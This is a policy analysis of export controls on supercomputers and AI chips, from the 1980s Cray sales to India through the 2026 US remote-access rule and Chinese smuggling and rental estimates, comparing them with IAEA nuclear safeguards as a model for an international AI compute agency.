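India asked to buy the XMP-24, a two-processor supercomputer from the American company Cray, to forecast the monsoon. American officials feared that India would use it to design nuclear weapons or that the technology would reach the Soviet Union, India's main arms supplier. They wanted Americans to operate the machine and inspectors to make unannounced visits. India refused both as infringements of its sovereignty, and the United States reportedly gave way in December 1986, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*. India was also considering a Japanese model, though Washington and Tokyo had agreed on rules for competing over the sale.

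In October 1987 India settled for the XMP-14, a single-processor version, at about $20 million (signing reported in the Los Angeles Times, *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*). A minister told India's upper house that the XMP-14's processor was identical to those in the XMP-24 (Rajya Sabha, 1987).

*Fray over Cray*, by Martin and Raghuram, reports that the United States barred the machine from space and nuclear research and kept it under direct American security until 1994. The restrictions had some effect. In 1992 the *Times of India* complained that the weather centre had turned away engineers who wanted to do calculations for a combat aircraft and missiles.

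The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)* sets out the terms that later buyers in countries such as India and China had to sign. The buyer promised not to use the computer for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the missiles to carry them, and needed American permission to move it, upgrade it or allow remote use. Security staff had to keep two years of usage logs, and American officials could inspect on short notice, read the logs, analyse the programs and check who the users were. American export rules still required such a plan in August 2026, according to CustomsMobile. An international body that wanted to inspect AI data centres could adopt many of the same terms.

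India also ordered a second Cray, for a research institute in Bangalore. Cray built it, but American officials argued for two years about safeguards, and in December 1992 India gave up on the purchase. Auerbach's *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (1993), a Washington Post article, describes the $10 million machine still in Cray's factory, stripped for testing spare parts.

By then India had its own supercomputer, the Param, which linked as many as 256 ordinary processors. According to UNIDO, the UN's industrial development agency, the government had started the programme in 1987, largely because of delays over the first Cray, with a three-year budget of about $12 million. A Param cost about $350,000. India sold some to universities in Canada, Britain and Germany and to two Russian research institutes, and none of these machines was subject to American conditions.

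Cray's managers said that the US government had created a competitor. Gary Milhollin, who ran a research group opposed to the spread of nuclear weapons, replied that India's ability to make a pistol was no reason to sell it an assault rifle. His argument has some merit. The newest Param was supposedly 28 times as powerful as the Cray that India had ordered, but in 1996 India's main nuclear research centre, which had its own parallel computers, still wanted a Cray for "high-speed jobs". A former Param engineer who had moved to Cray's parent company said that the Param had given inexact results on a weather program, but the head of the Param programme disputed this.

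Supporters of the controls told Johnston that the refusal had delayed India's nuclear weapons programme, but this is hard to check. India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998.

### Counting theoretical operations

From the early 1990s, American rules measured computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The exporter worked out how many additions or multiplications each processor could do per second, counting a 64-bit operation in full and a 32-bit operation as two-thirds. The exporter then added up the processors' speeds, counting each processor after the first at no more than 75% of its speed. A server with eight processors of 4,000 MTOPS each would score 4,000 + 7 × 3,000 = 25,000 MTOPS.

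The American government kept raising the level above which exporters needed a licence. The figures from 1996 onwards are for civilian buyers in about 50 countries, including China, Russia and India. Military buyers there faced a lower limit until August 2000.

| Rule or announcement | Licence needed above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
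| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, doubling about once a year. The United States decided on the first big increase alone in 1993. Japan objected and raised its own limit by less.

Officials set these limits based on which computers would soon be on sale. In August 2000 they expected a common eight-processor server to reach 26,000 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) within months, so they set the limit at 28,000. The law also required the President to tell Congress about every significant military use of computers below the new limit. *Export Controls* (2000), a report by GAO, the investigative office of Congress, found that the President's report covered 22 of the 172 known uses. American engineers had designed the F-22 fighter with a 958-MTOPS computer,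 so a limit that rose with the market could not stop other countries from getting computers capable of such work.

Computer companies argued that foreign rivals would make any sale that export controls blocked. In 1998, GAO's *Export Controls* testimony found little support for this. American manufacturers reported losing no sales to foreign competitors in the 50 or so countries concerned, and those countries could not freely buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers. The United States and its allies therefore still controlled the supply of complete high-end machines after Washington relaxed the limit.

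### Clusters of ordinary computers

The supply of processors was harder to control, because a buyer could legally import hundreds of machines and connect them at home. By 1999 engineers had linked readily available computers into clusters of up to 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit the US government set in August 2000. A GAO photograph shows a cluster at a research centre in India. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory warned that ignoring clustering led to "a false sense of security".

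Officials at the Los Alamos laboratory told GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build, because staff had to do by hand much of the scheduling and data handling that a supercomputer maker's software would have automated. Still, GAO called the whole control system ineffective, and none of the three replacement measures that a government advisory committee had examined would have solved the problem.

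MTOPS was also a poor measure of a single machine's performance. It depended almost entirely on the processor's clock speed and ignored how quickly data arrived from memory or from other processors. Actual performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two.

In April 2006 the United States replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance, which other countries had agreed in December 2005 to adopt. The new formula counts only operations on numbers of at least 64 bits, and multiplies the speed of vector processors, a specialised type used in traditional supercomputers, by 0.9 and that of all others by 0.3. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) set the limit at 0.75 trillion weighted operations a second. That equals about 0.83 trillion unweighted operations a second for a vector machine and 2.5 trillion for a cluster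 of ordinary processors.

The bureau was fairly open that it had stopped trying to control clusters because China already had some among the world's 500 fastest computers. It concentrated instead on specialised machines that other countries could not easily copy. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the President had again not fully met the legal requirement to justify the change.

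The 2006 formula would be useless for AI because it doesn't count calculations on the shorter numbers that AI mostly uses. Today's measure, TPP, includes them. Clusters are still a problem because an AI data centre is a cluster, and the American rules of November 2026 deal with this by adding up the chips in a data centre. AI chips are easier to control than the processors of 2000 because they have few suppliers, whereas companies sold those processors by the tens of thousands a month for ordinary servers and PCs.

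### Checks after delivery

From 1996, exporters could sell computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS to Russia without a licence if they believed the buyer was civilian. In February 1997 Russia's atomic energy minister announced that his ministry had bought several American supercomputers for a nuclear weapons laboratory. The seller, Silicon Graphics, said it had thought the computers were for environmental science. Johnston points out that the laboratory's website mentioned its work on nuclear explosives. Milhollin told Congress that the government would probably never have known about the sale if the minister had not boasted about it.

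Congress responded with a law that required officials to check every computer above 2,000 MTOPS after delivery to the countries of concern. China allowed no such checks until 1998. In January 2002 a Commerce Department official testified that inspectors had a backlog of about 700 visits, some of them for computers too old to matter, and that China had refused access to some advanced machines. A 1994 GAO report had found that American embassies often sent local staff to do the checks unsupervised, and that embassy officials lacked technical training.

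Removing a computer from a place where it wasn't allowed could be slow, even after inspectors or intelligence agencies had found it. A Chinese military institute's machine went back to the United States in 1997, the year it was sold, but moving 16 IBM computers out of another weapons laboratory in Russia took two years of negotiations. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that those computers went to a new commercial centre in the same town.

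Raising the limit also removed safeguards from machines that had previously required them. American reviewers had opposed the sale of a Cray to a secret Israeli site because no American could visit the site. After the limit rose to 7,000 MTOPS, the machine no longer counted as a supercomputer, and the U.S. government approved the sale without a security plan, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site*.

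### The Wassenaar Arrangement

CoCom closed in 1994, partly because its members no longer agreed on which countries to restrict. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began in 1996 and has 42 members, including the United States, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Russia, but not China or Taiwan.

Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agree by consensus on lists of weapons and dual-use goods and write the lists into their own laws. Each member decides for itself whether to license a sale, whereas CoCom's members could block one another's sales. Members tell one another about refusals, but if Germany refuses to sell a computer to some country, Japan may still sell that country the same model.

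The consensus rule allowed any CoCom member to block the sale of an embargoed computer, whereas in the Wassenaar Arrangement it allows any member to block a new control. Russia, a member of the arrangement, has had a strong reason to block new controls since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The members do not publish their debates, but American officials have blamed Russia for stopping most proposals on new technology. The main controls on AI chips since 2022 have been adopted outside the arrangement.

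The United States and its allies have started to get around Russia's veto by adopting matching national control lists. In September 2024 the United States put new controls on quantum computers and some chipmaking equipment, and waived the licence requirement for countries with equivalent controls. Britain, France, Spain and Canada had already adopted similar lists. But these countries can't block one another's sales, as CoCom's members could.

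## How well do today's export controls on AI chips work?

The American controls that began in October 2022 have left Chinese companies with much less AI computing power than American ones. But smugglers have taken hundreds of thousands of chips into China, and Chinese companies have rented many more in data centres abroad, a practice that the United States tried to restrict only in November 2026.

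### Four years of changing limits

The first rules restricted a chip only if it had a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia slowed the connections on two of its best chips and sold the new versions in China as the A800 and H800. An H800 does the arithmetic for AI as fast as an H100. Gregory Allen, an analyst at CSIS, told Congress that the problem was clear inside the government by December 2022, but officials took until October 2023 to fix it. Nvidia's disclosed sales to China during that year exceeded $9 billion. DeepSeek later trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

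The October 2023 rules dropped the limit on connections and added one on performance density, which is roughly a chip's TPP divided by its area. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explains that the new limit was meant to stop buyers from replacing a restricted chip with several smaller ones. The rules also covered Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries and required licences for exports to several dozen more countries, to stop chips from reaching China through them.

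Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of 2,368, just under the new limit of 2,400, one of several. The H20's TPP is only about 15% of the H100's, but it has faster memory, so it runs trained models well. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the United States began requiring licences for them in April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Those chips had the arithmetic capacity of about 220,000 H100s.

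In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, the closest any government has come to rationing AI chips worldwide. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) lists 18 allies, including Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Taiwan, that could have bought chips without individual licences. The United States would have refused nearly all sales to China and other countries under American arms embargoes.

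Most other countries, including Poland and India, would have had a national cap of about 50,000 H100s over three years. Each buyer there could also have imported the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s (26.9 million TPP) a year without a licence. Large American cloud companies could have built data centres in these countries under a general authorisation if they kept at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and allied countries.

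Chip companies and some American allies protested. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes. The caps were never really tested. In March 2026 the administration also withdrew a draft that would have given large orders more scrutiny than small ones.

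Policy on direct sales to China changed even more often. The United States allowed sales of the H20 again in July 2025, but China then restricted imports. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips, which made it possible to license the H200. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance reportedly wanted 400,000 H200s between them. According to The Online Citizen's *ByteDance deploying 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia* (2026), Chinese customs at first blocked the chips, and Beijing later told companies they could buy some but should prioritize Chinese hardware. In March American officials said Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China.

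### The rule of November 2026

From 2023 the United States required a licence to sell advanced chips to a Chinese company anywhere in the world. But a Chinese company could apparently rent the same chips from a data centre in Malaysia without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, is mainly meant to stop this.

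An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or about 20 other countries under American arms embargoes. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. It applies to data centres in every foreign country, including close allies such as Japan. The bureau will review applications case by case. A different control covers separate stacks of high-bandwidth memory.

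The licence requirement still applies after delivery. If a Thai data centre buys chips for local customers and later rents them to Alibaba above the threshold, whoever makes that change needs a licence. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

An operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading the chips over several buildings. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule adds together "linked data centers", meaning sites whose networks let them share work and data as one system. However, a Chinese company that rented 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators would apparently stay within the limit. The connections between those sites would be too slow to train one large model well, but each site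 could run its own copies of a finished model.

A company that sells chips to a data centre must obtain the data centre's records of screening its clients, including whether companies or people in restricted countries own or control any of them. If the data centre refuses or cannot provide enough information, the law presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt first. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the rule extends to a non-Chinese customer that trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. This is a demanding requirement for a server distributor, which may therefore need to know what the customers of a data centre's clients are doing.

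The licence requirement does not apply to computing used exclusively for "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that chooses videos on TikTok, if someone files a report with the bureau. Systems that generate new content do not qualify. This exception is risky because the bureau can't tell from a report what a server in Johor is running.

The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau considers diversion likely. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier reports each month on the buyer, the destination, the chip model, its TPP and the quantity. A Malaysian company therefore has worse access to Nvidia chips in Malaysia than Microsoft does. According to the National Law Review (2026), reviewers will consider how effective each country's own export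 controls are and how well it cooperates with American enforcement.

Another part deals with Chinese companies that design chips and have them made abroad. In 2024 TechInsights found a TSMC-made die in a Huawei AI processor, although American rules had barred Huawei from using TSMC since 2020. Factories already had to presume that an advanced logic chip was a restricted AI chip unless they had evidence to the contrary. The new rule removes some ways of overcoming that presumption when the designer is in China or another listed country.

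The rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, including its country tiers and its control on exporting the parameters of trained models, so the United States now relies more heavily on controlling hardware.

### How strict is 12 million TPP?

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,832, so a data centre crosses the 12,000,000 threshold with its 758th H100. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives the equivalent for newer chips as 334 B200s or 223 B300s. Nvidia sells B300s in racks of 72, so four racks are enough to cross the threshold.

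That is a small installation by the standards of the leading developers. DeepSeek trained V3 in less than two months on 2,048 H800s, which have the same TPP as the H100 and would together be 2.7 times the threshold. At that rate, 758 of the chips could have done the same work in about five months. A Chinese company could therefore stay just under the threshold and still train a model of V3's size, though frontier models now use far more computation.

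The existing rental business is much larger. The Online Citizen, relaying a *Wall Street Journal* report, describes ByteDance's plan to use 36,000 B200s in Malaysia at a cost of about $2.5 billion. At a TPP of 36,000 each, the chips would have a combined TPP of about 1.3 billion, or 108 times the threshold. If officials enforce the rule and refuse most licences, it would substantially affect companies like ByteDance.

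The rule does not apply to data centres in the United States, because chips installed there have not left the country. This large gap still lets a Chinese company legally rent Nvidia chips in Virginia, even though American officials could inspect a data centre there far more easily than one in Malaysia.

### Can the bureau regulate a service?

The Bureau of Industry and Security has legal authority over exports of goods, software and technology. Renting out computing time sends none of these to the customer, and the bureau used to advise that its regulations did not cover providing computational capacity. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over such rentals. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 (Li, *US extends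 AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it has not become law.

The bureau answers that it is still regulating hardware. A licence for new chips can depend on how the buyer will use them, as licences for supercomputers did in the 1980s. American export regulations also treat a change of end use inside a foreign country as a transfer, which may need its own licence. This argument is fairly strong for new sales, but weaker for a data centre that was already renting chips to Alibaba before the rule and continues to do so, because the end use has not changed. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which prohibition such a data centre would be breaking.

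The bureau now says that its 2023 rules, which restricted exports "for an entity" headquartered in China, always covered chips in third countries if a Chinese company had remote use of more than 50% of a data centre's computing power. It says companies in breach should report themselves. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's statements about earlier deals "contestable". In May 2025 the bureau had told companies that renting chips for Chinese AI training was a warning sign of possible military or weapons use. Many would have taken this to mean that ordinary commercial training was allowed.

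A court might never settle the matter, since Congress exempted most export control decisions from the usual judicial review. Foreign data centres may comply anyway, because they need Nvidia's next generation of chips.

### How many chips have smugglers taken into China?

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of all the computing power in the country.

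In the first calculation, Epoch AI added up allegations from indictments and press investigations about chips leaving legal supply chains. The total was nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lowered this figure to allow for false or exaggerated claims and for chips that never reached China. It then raised the figure on the assumption that investigators had detected between 10% and 80% of the trade, with 25% as the middle value. The result was about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

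The second estimate looks at the grey market in China, where reselling controlled chips is legal. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of sellers by the number of chips each one sold. For 2024 it assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each handling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. After allowing for chips that bypass these sellers, it arrived at about 700,000 chips.

Both calculations depend on guesses. The 25% detection rate draws on evidence about tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be nothing like chip smuggling. Two documented cases, involving the server maker Supermicro and the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, account for about 250,000 of the 280,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's list. American prosecutors accuse several Supermicro employees of sending $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that passed most of them on to China, but the indictment specifically traces only $510 million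 worth there.

Other estimates are similar in size. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated a cumulative total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI used much of the CNAS method for its second calculation.

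Customs records provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. If the roughly $3 billion difference was spent on servers like those in the Supermicro case, it would have bought about 170,000 H100-equivalents. Countries' trade figures often differ for innocent reasons, but this gap is large and covers only one route.

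### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, founded in 2023, has imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth about $4.6 billion. When Nvidia listed the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The other 50,000 or so might be in China, in storage or in data centres that Nvidia did not see. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors have not charged it.

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. In June 2025 Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and American agents inspected a site with officers from Singapore. Yet a Malaysian subsidiary reportedly kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for another eight months, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*.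 Nvidia says it had the department's permission.

The Commerce Department did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List until November 2026, Raj's *Explained* reported. Eight days earlier, Senator Maria Cantwell had complained that the department had delayed despite repeated warnings, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*.

The Trump administration says it has charged 17 people in six investigations into the smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of chips. Prosecutions can deter middlemen and reveal their earlier shipments, but they rarely recover the chips. They also depend on help from host countries. Malaysia has said it will tell its data centres not to host or serve Megaspeed or the six other companies listed with it, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed*. Checks that confirm a chip's location might have revealed sooner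 that the 50,000 chips were missing.

### How much does China rent?

Renting chips abroad leaves less evidence than smuggling them because it was apparently legal and no chips cross the Chinese border. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) concludes that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have relied mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to train their most advanced models. It found much less information on how many chips Chinese companies rent inside the United States.

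*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates upper and lower limits for the total. Cloud providers headquartered in the US own about 16 million H100-equivalents. After subtracting what American AI developers rent, the article estimates that Chinese companies could be using between 670,000 and 9 million. The upper figure is a ceiling on what might be available, since the cloud providers and their other customers need many of the same chips. The article mainly concludes that nobody knows the true amount, and that providers do not seem to share their figures with the US government.

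| How Chinese companies get computing power | Estimate in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Legal imports and Chinese-made chips | 1.16 million |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) |
| Chips rented from American cloud providers | 670,000 to 9 million |

The central estimate for smuggling and the lowest for renting bring the total to about 2.5 million, which is more than twice the figure in the first row and about an eighth of the world's supply. If renting were close to the upper estimate, the controls would have done little to limit Chinese companies' access to computing power and would mainly have changed where the chips are.

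### Have the controls slowed China down?

The best argument that the controls have worked is that China has much less AI computing power than the United States. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Huawei's big data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. American companies had more money to spend and might have led without controls. But Chinese companies wanted more chips than they could get. The 400,000 H200s they asked for would have increased their legal stock by about a third, and buyers on the grey market have paid up to twice the manufacturer's price.

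Chinese factories have not made up the difference. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. If Huawei can't get foreign memory, that figure could fall to around 1% by 2028, as Nvidia grows faster. In 2025 Huawei was reportedly aiming to make 400,000 Ascend 910 chips. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI judged that output too small for frontier training, because several developers had to share the chips and many had defects.

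Critics reply that the controls have given China a reason to build its own chip industry and a protected market for it. Before 2022, Alibaba had little reason to buy a slower Chinese chip that would not run its existing software. Now Chinese companies cannot count on getting Nvidia's chips, and their government has discouraged them from buying even the ones that the US permits. Each order that goes to Huawei instead of Nvidia helps pay for Huawei's next design and gives programmers more reason to write software for its chips. Huawei has already overtaken Nvidia in the Chinese market, according to Epoch AI.

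The controls probably sped up this shift, but they did not start it. China set up a state investment fund for chips in 2014, and the United States cut Huawei off from many suppliers in 2019. China also had good reason to want its own factories regardless of the controls. Epoch AI estimates that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in chip supply as the US economy.

These two arguments are compatible, since the controls could reduce China's computing power now and still help its chip industry in the long run. Which effect is larger depends largely on whether the limits on memory and manufacturing equipment remain effective. A ban on finished chips alone would give Huawei a captive market without restricting how many chips it could make. So far the equipment and memory controls seem to have kept Huawei from taking full advantage of that market, but a Chinese breakthrough in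 either technology would quickly change that.

A shortage of chips is also only a rough guide to the quality of a country's AI, since DeepSeek trained a very good model on its H800s. The controls do more to limit how many models Chinese companies can test and how many users they can serve.

### What could an international body take from this?

Much of the November rule could go into a treaty with few changes. It already contains three things an international body would need: a way to add up the chips in a data centre, a definition of linked sites, and a rule for data centres whose operators refuse to identify their customers. The monthly reports on chips sent to the five countries are an early form of register. Only the American government receives them now, so Malaysia or China could not use them to check anyone else's behaviour.

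A treaty would have to drop the limits by nationality, because China would not sign one that kept them. An American company may use as many chips as it can afford in Malaysia, while all the Chinese customers of a data centre there may together use no more than 757 H100s unless the operator gets a licence. A neutral rule might apply to any company above a certain size, or to any training run above a certain number of operations, but it would restrict OpenAI as well as Alibaba, and no American chip control has yet limited how many chips an American company may own at home.

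An agreement that included China could cover places that American rules cannot. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling spans a wide range largely because nobody outside China can inspect the buyers. If China declared its data centres and allowed inspections, officials could look for undeclared chips where they are used, instead of trying to catch every front company in Southeast Asia. They could also count Huawei's own chips, which can move around China without an American export licence.

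Speed would be a problem for an international body. A chip designer needs only months to adapt a product to a new limit. The United States, acting alone, took about a year to deal with the A800 and about two years to blacklist Megaspeed, and a body that needed the United States and China to agree would probably be slower. Letting technical staff change a threshold immediately, with governments able to overrule them later, would help, much as the draft by Scher and colleagues allows in emergencies.

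Chip controls are also part of wider trade bargaining, and China has retaliated with controls of its own. In September 2025 the United States tried to stop blacklisted companies from trading through subsidiaries by extending the blacklist to any company at least 50% owned by them. It suspended the change six weeks later, after trade talks with China (Swanson 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*). The suspension has since been extended to 10 January 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Closed-Door Talks on Exporting Cutting-Edge Tech*. Other countries would have little reason to rely on a safety limit that either side could trade away for lower tariffs.

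China's reaction to the H20 and H200 suggests that an offer of chips would not be enough to persuade it to join an agreement. Beijing held back purchases that Washington had approved, even though China's largest companies wanted the chips. Washington had banned the H20 and allowed it again within a few months, so Chinese officials had reason to doubt that any supply would last. An international body would have to guarantee deliveries to members that kept the rules, and the United States would have to give up the power to stop those deliveries on its own.

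## How far does the comparison with nuclear safeguards hold?

The comparison with nuclear safeguards holds fairly well for counting AI chips, but poorly for judging what their owners do with them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) tracks uranium and plutonium in most countries, and a similar agency could track chips. However, the IAEA inspects very little in the countries that have nuclear weapons, whereas a chip agency would most need to inspect the two countries furthest ahead in AI.

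### The plan for international ownership

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises this to 3–5% for most reactors and about 90% for weapons. Plutonium, the other route to a bomb, forms in reactor fuel, and a reprocessing plant can separate it out.

In March 1946 an American committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that an international authority own or control the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make material for a bomb. Countries could run safer facilities under licence. The committee doubted that inspectors could tell whether a national enrichment plant was secretly serving a weapons programme. If only the authority could run such plants, finding a national one would prove a violation.

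Bernard Baruch, President Truman's representative, presented a tougher version at the United Nations in June 1946. The Security Council's permanent members would have no veto over punishments for breaking the rules, and the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union, which was already working on its own bomb, wanted countries to ban and destroy the weapons first. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further because it needed Soviet agreement.

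*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They attribute the failure of the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, to Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. One of them concludes that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and that rivals will not think a plan fair if it locks in one country's lead. A treaty that froze chip stocks at their present level would lock in an American lead, because the United States has received about seven times as much AI computing power as China.

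### What exists instead

In his "Atoms for Peace" speech in December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed sharing nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. His proposal led to the IAEA, whose statute took effect in 1957. The statute gives the agency the job of both promoting peaceful nuclear technology and applying safeguards, which are the declarations and inspections used to check whether anyone is diverting material to weapons. But joining the agency does not oblige a country to open all its nuclear facilities to inspectors.

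Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which countries began signing in 1968, those without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted safeguards. In return, they got access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the countries with weapons would pursue disarmament (*The Open-Weight Paradox*, 2026). According to one work that Hatz reviewed, the treaty became possible only when the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading.

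Most countries have comprehensive safeguards agreements with the IAEA, which cover all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accept safeguards only on specified items. The five countries that the treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states, including the United States and China, voluntarily give the agency lists of eligible facilities, and the agency chooses some to inspect. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that for 2024 the agency could conclude only that nuclear material in the selected facilities had stayed in peaceful use or had left safeguards as the agreements allowed.

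A chip agency that copied these agreements would inspect Brazil thoroughly but hardly inspect the United States or China. The arms treaties between Washington and Moscow are a better model for those two countries, because each side inspected the other. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how teams of 30 monitors lived beside missile factories in the other country and checked any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile.

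Separate rules govern nuclear exports. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids its members to supply nuclear material or specialised equipment to countries without nuclear weapons unless safeguards apply. In 1974 India, which had not signed, tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. The main exporters then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members, including China and Russia. Its guidelines require safeguards on sales of nuclear goods and also cover ordinary industrial goods that could help a weapons programme. The IAEA is not a member, and each government issues its own licences. The group can make exceptions for political reasons, as it did for India in 2008 at the urging of the United States.

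American chip controls resemble nuclear suppliers' export controls, but without the inspectors or the promise of access. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests combining export controls with international compliance checks, so that members would export large quantities of advanced chips to a country only after an international agency had found it compliant.

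### How inspectors balance the books

The core of the IAEA's work is material accountancy, which resembles a stock check in a warehouse. The country declares how much nuclear material it has and where. Each plant records what enters and leaves, and from time to time the operator measures everything on site. Inspectors check the records against the material by counting and weighing containers, using radiation detectors and sending samples to a laboratory. Between visits, cameras and tamper-evident seals show whether anyone has touched stored material.

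The inspectors then work out how much is missing:

Material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships 290 kg. It should have 510 kg left. If the operator measures only 508 kg, 2 kg are unaccounted for.

A shortfall in measured material does not prove theft, because powder sticks to pipes and instruments are imprecise. The IAEA's glossary of safeguards terms gives an expected uncertainty of 1% for plutonium reprocessing. Japan's Rokkasho plant is designed to separate about 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, so the uncertainty in its annual balance would be about 80 kg.

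The agency judges how serious a loss is by the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material that might be enough to make a bomb. This is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium (enriched to 20% or more). The figures allow for losses in manufacture. For comparison, the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium. The uncertainty at Rokkasho would therefore equal ten significant quantities, so inspectors at a plant of that size cannot rely on an annual balance alone.

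The agency also considers how quickly a country could turn the material into parts for a bomb. It estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium still in used reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. The shorter the time, the more often inspectors need to visit.

Chips are easier to account for than plutonium powder because they can be counted. When a plant handles only separate, countable items, such as complete fuel assemblies, the International Atomic Energy Agency expects the amount unaccounted for to be zero. A chip agency could set the same standard. If a data centre's records showed 10,000 chips and inspectors found 9,990, measurement error could not explain the ten missing chips.

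### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in the 1980s IAEA inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material it had declared at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found it all accounted for. But Iraq was secretly trying to enrich uranium, partly in buildings at Tuwaitha that the inspectors did not visit. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they uncovered a weapons programme employing thousands of people. In June 1991, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots as inspectors filmed lorries taking equipment away from a site near Fallujah.

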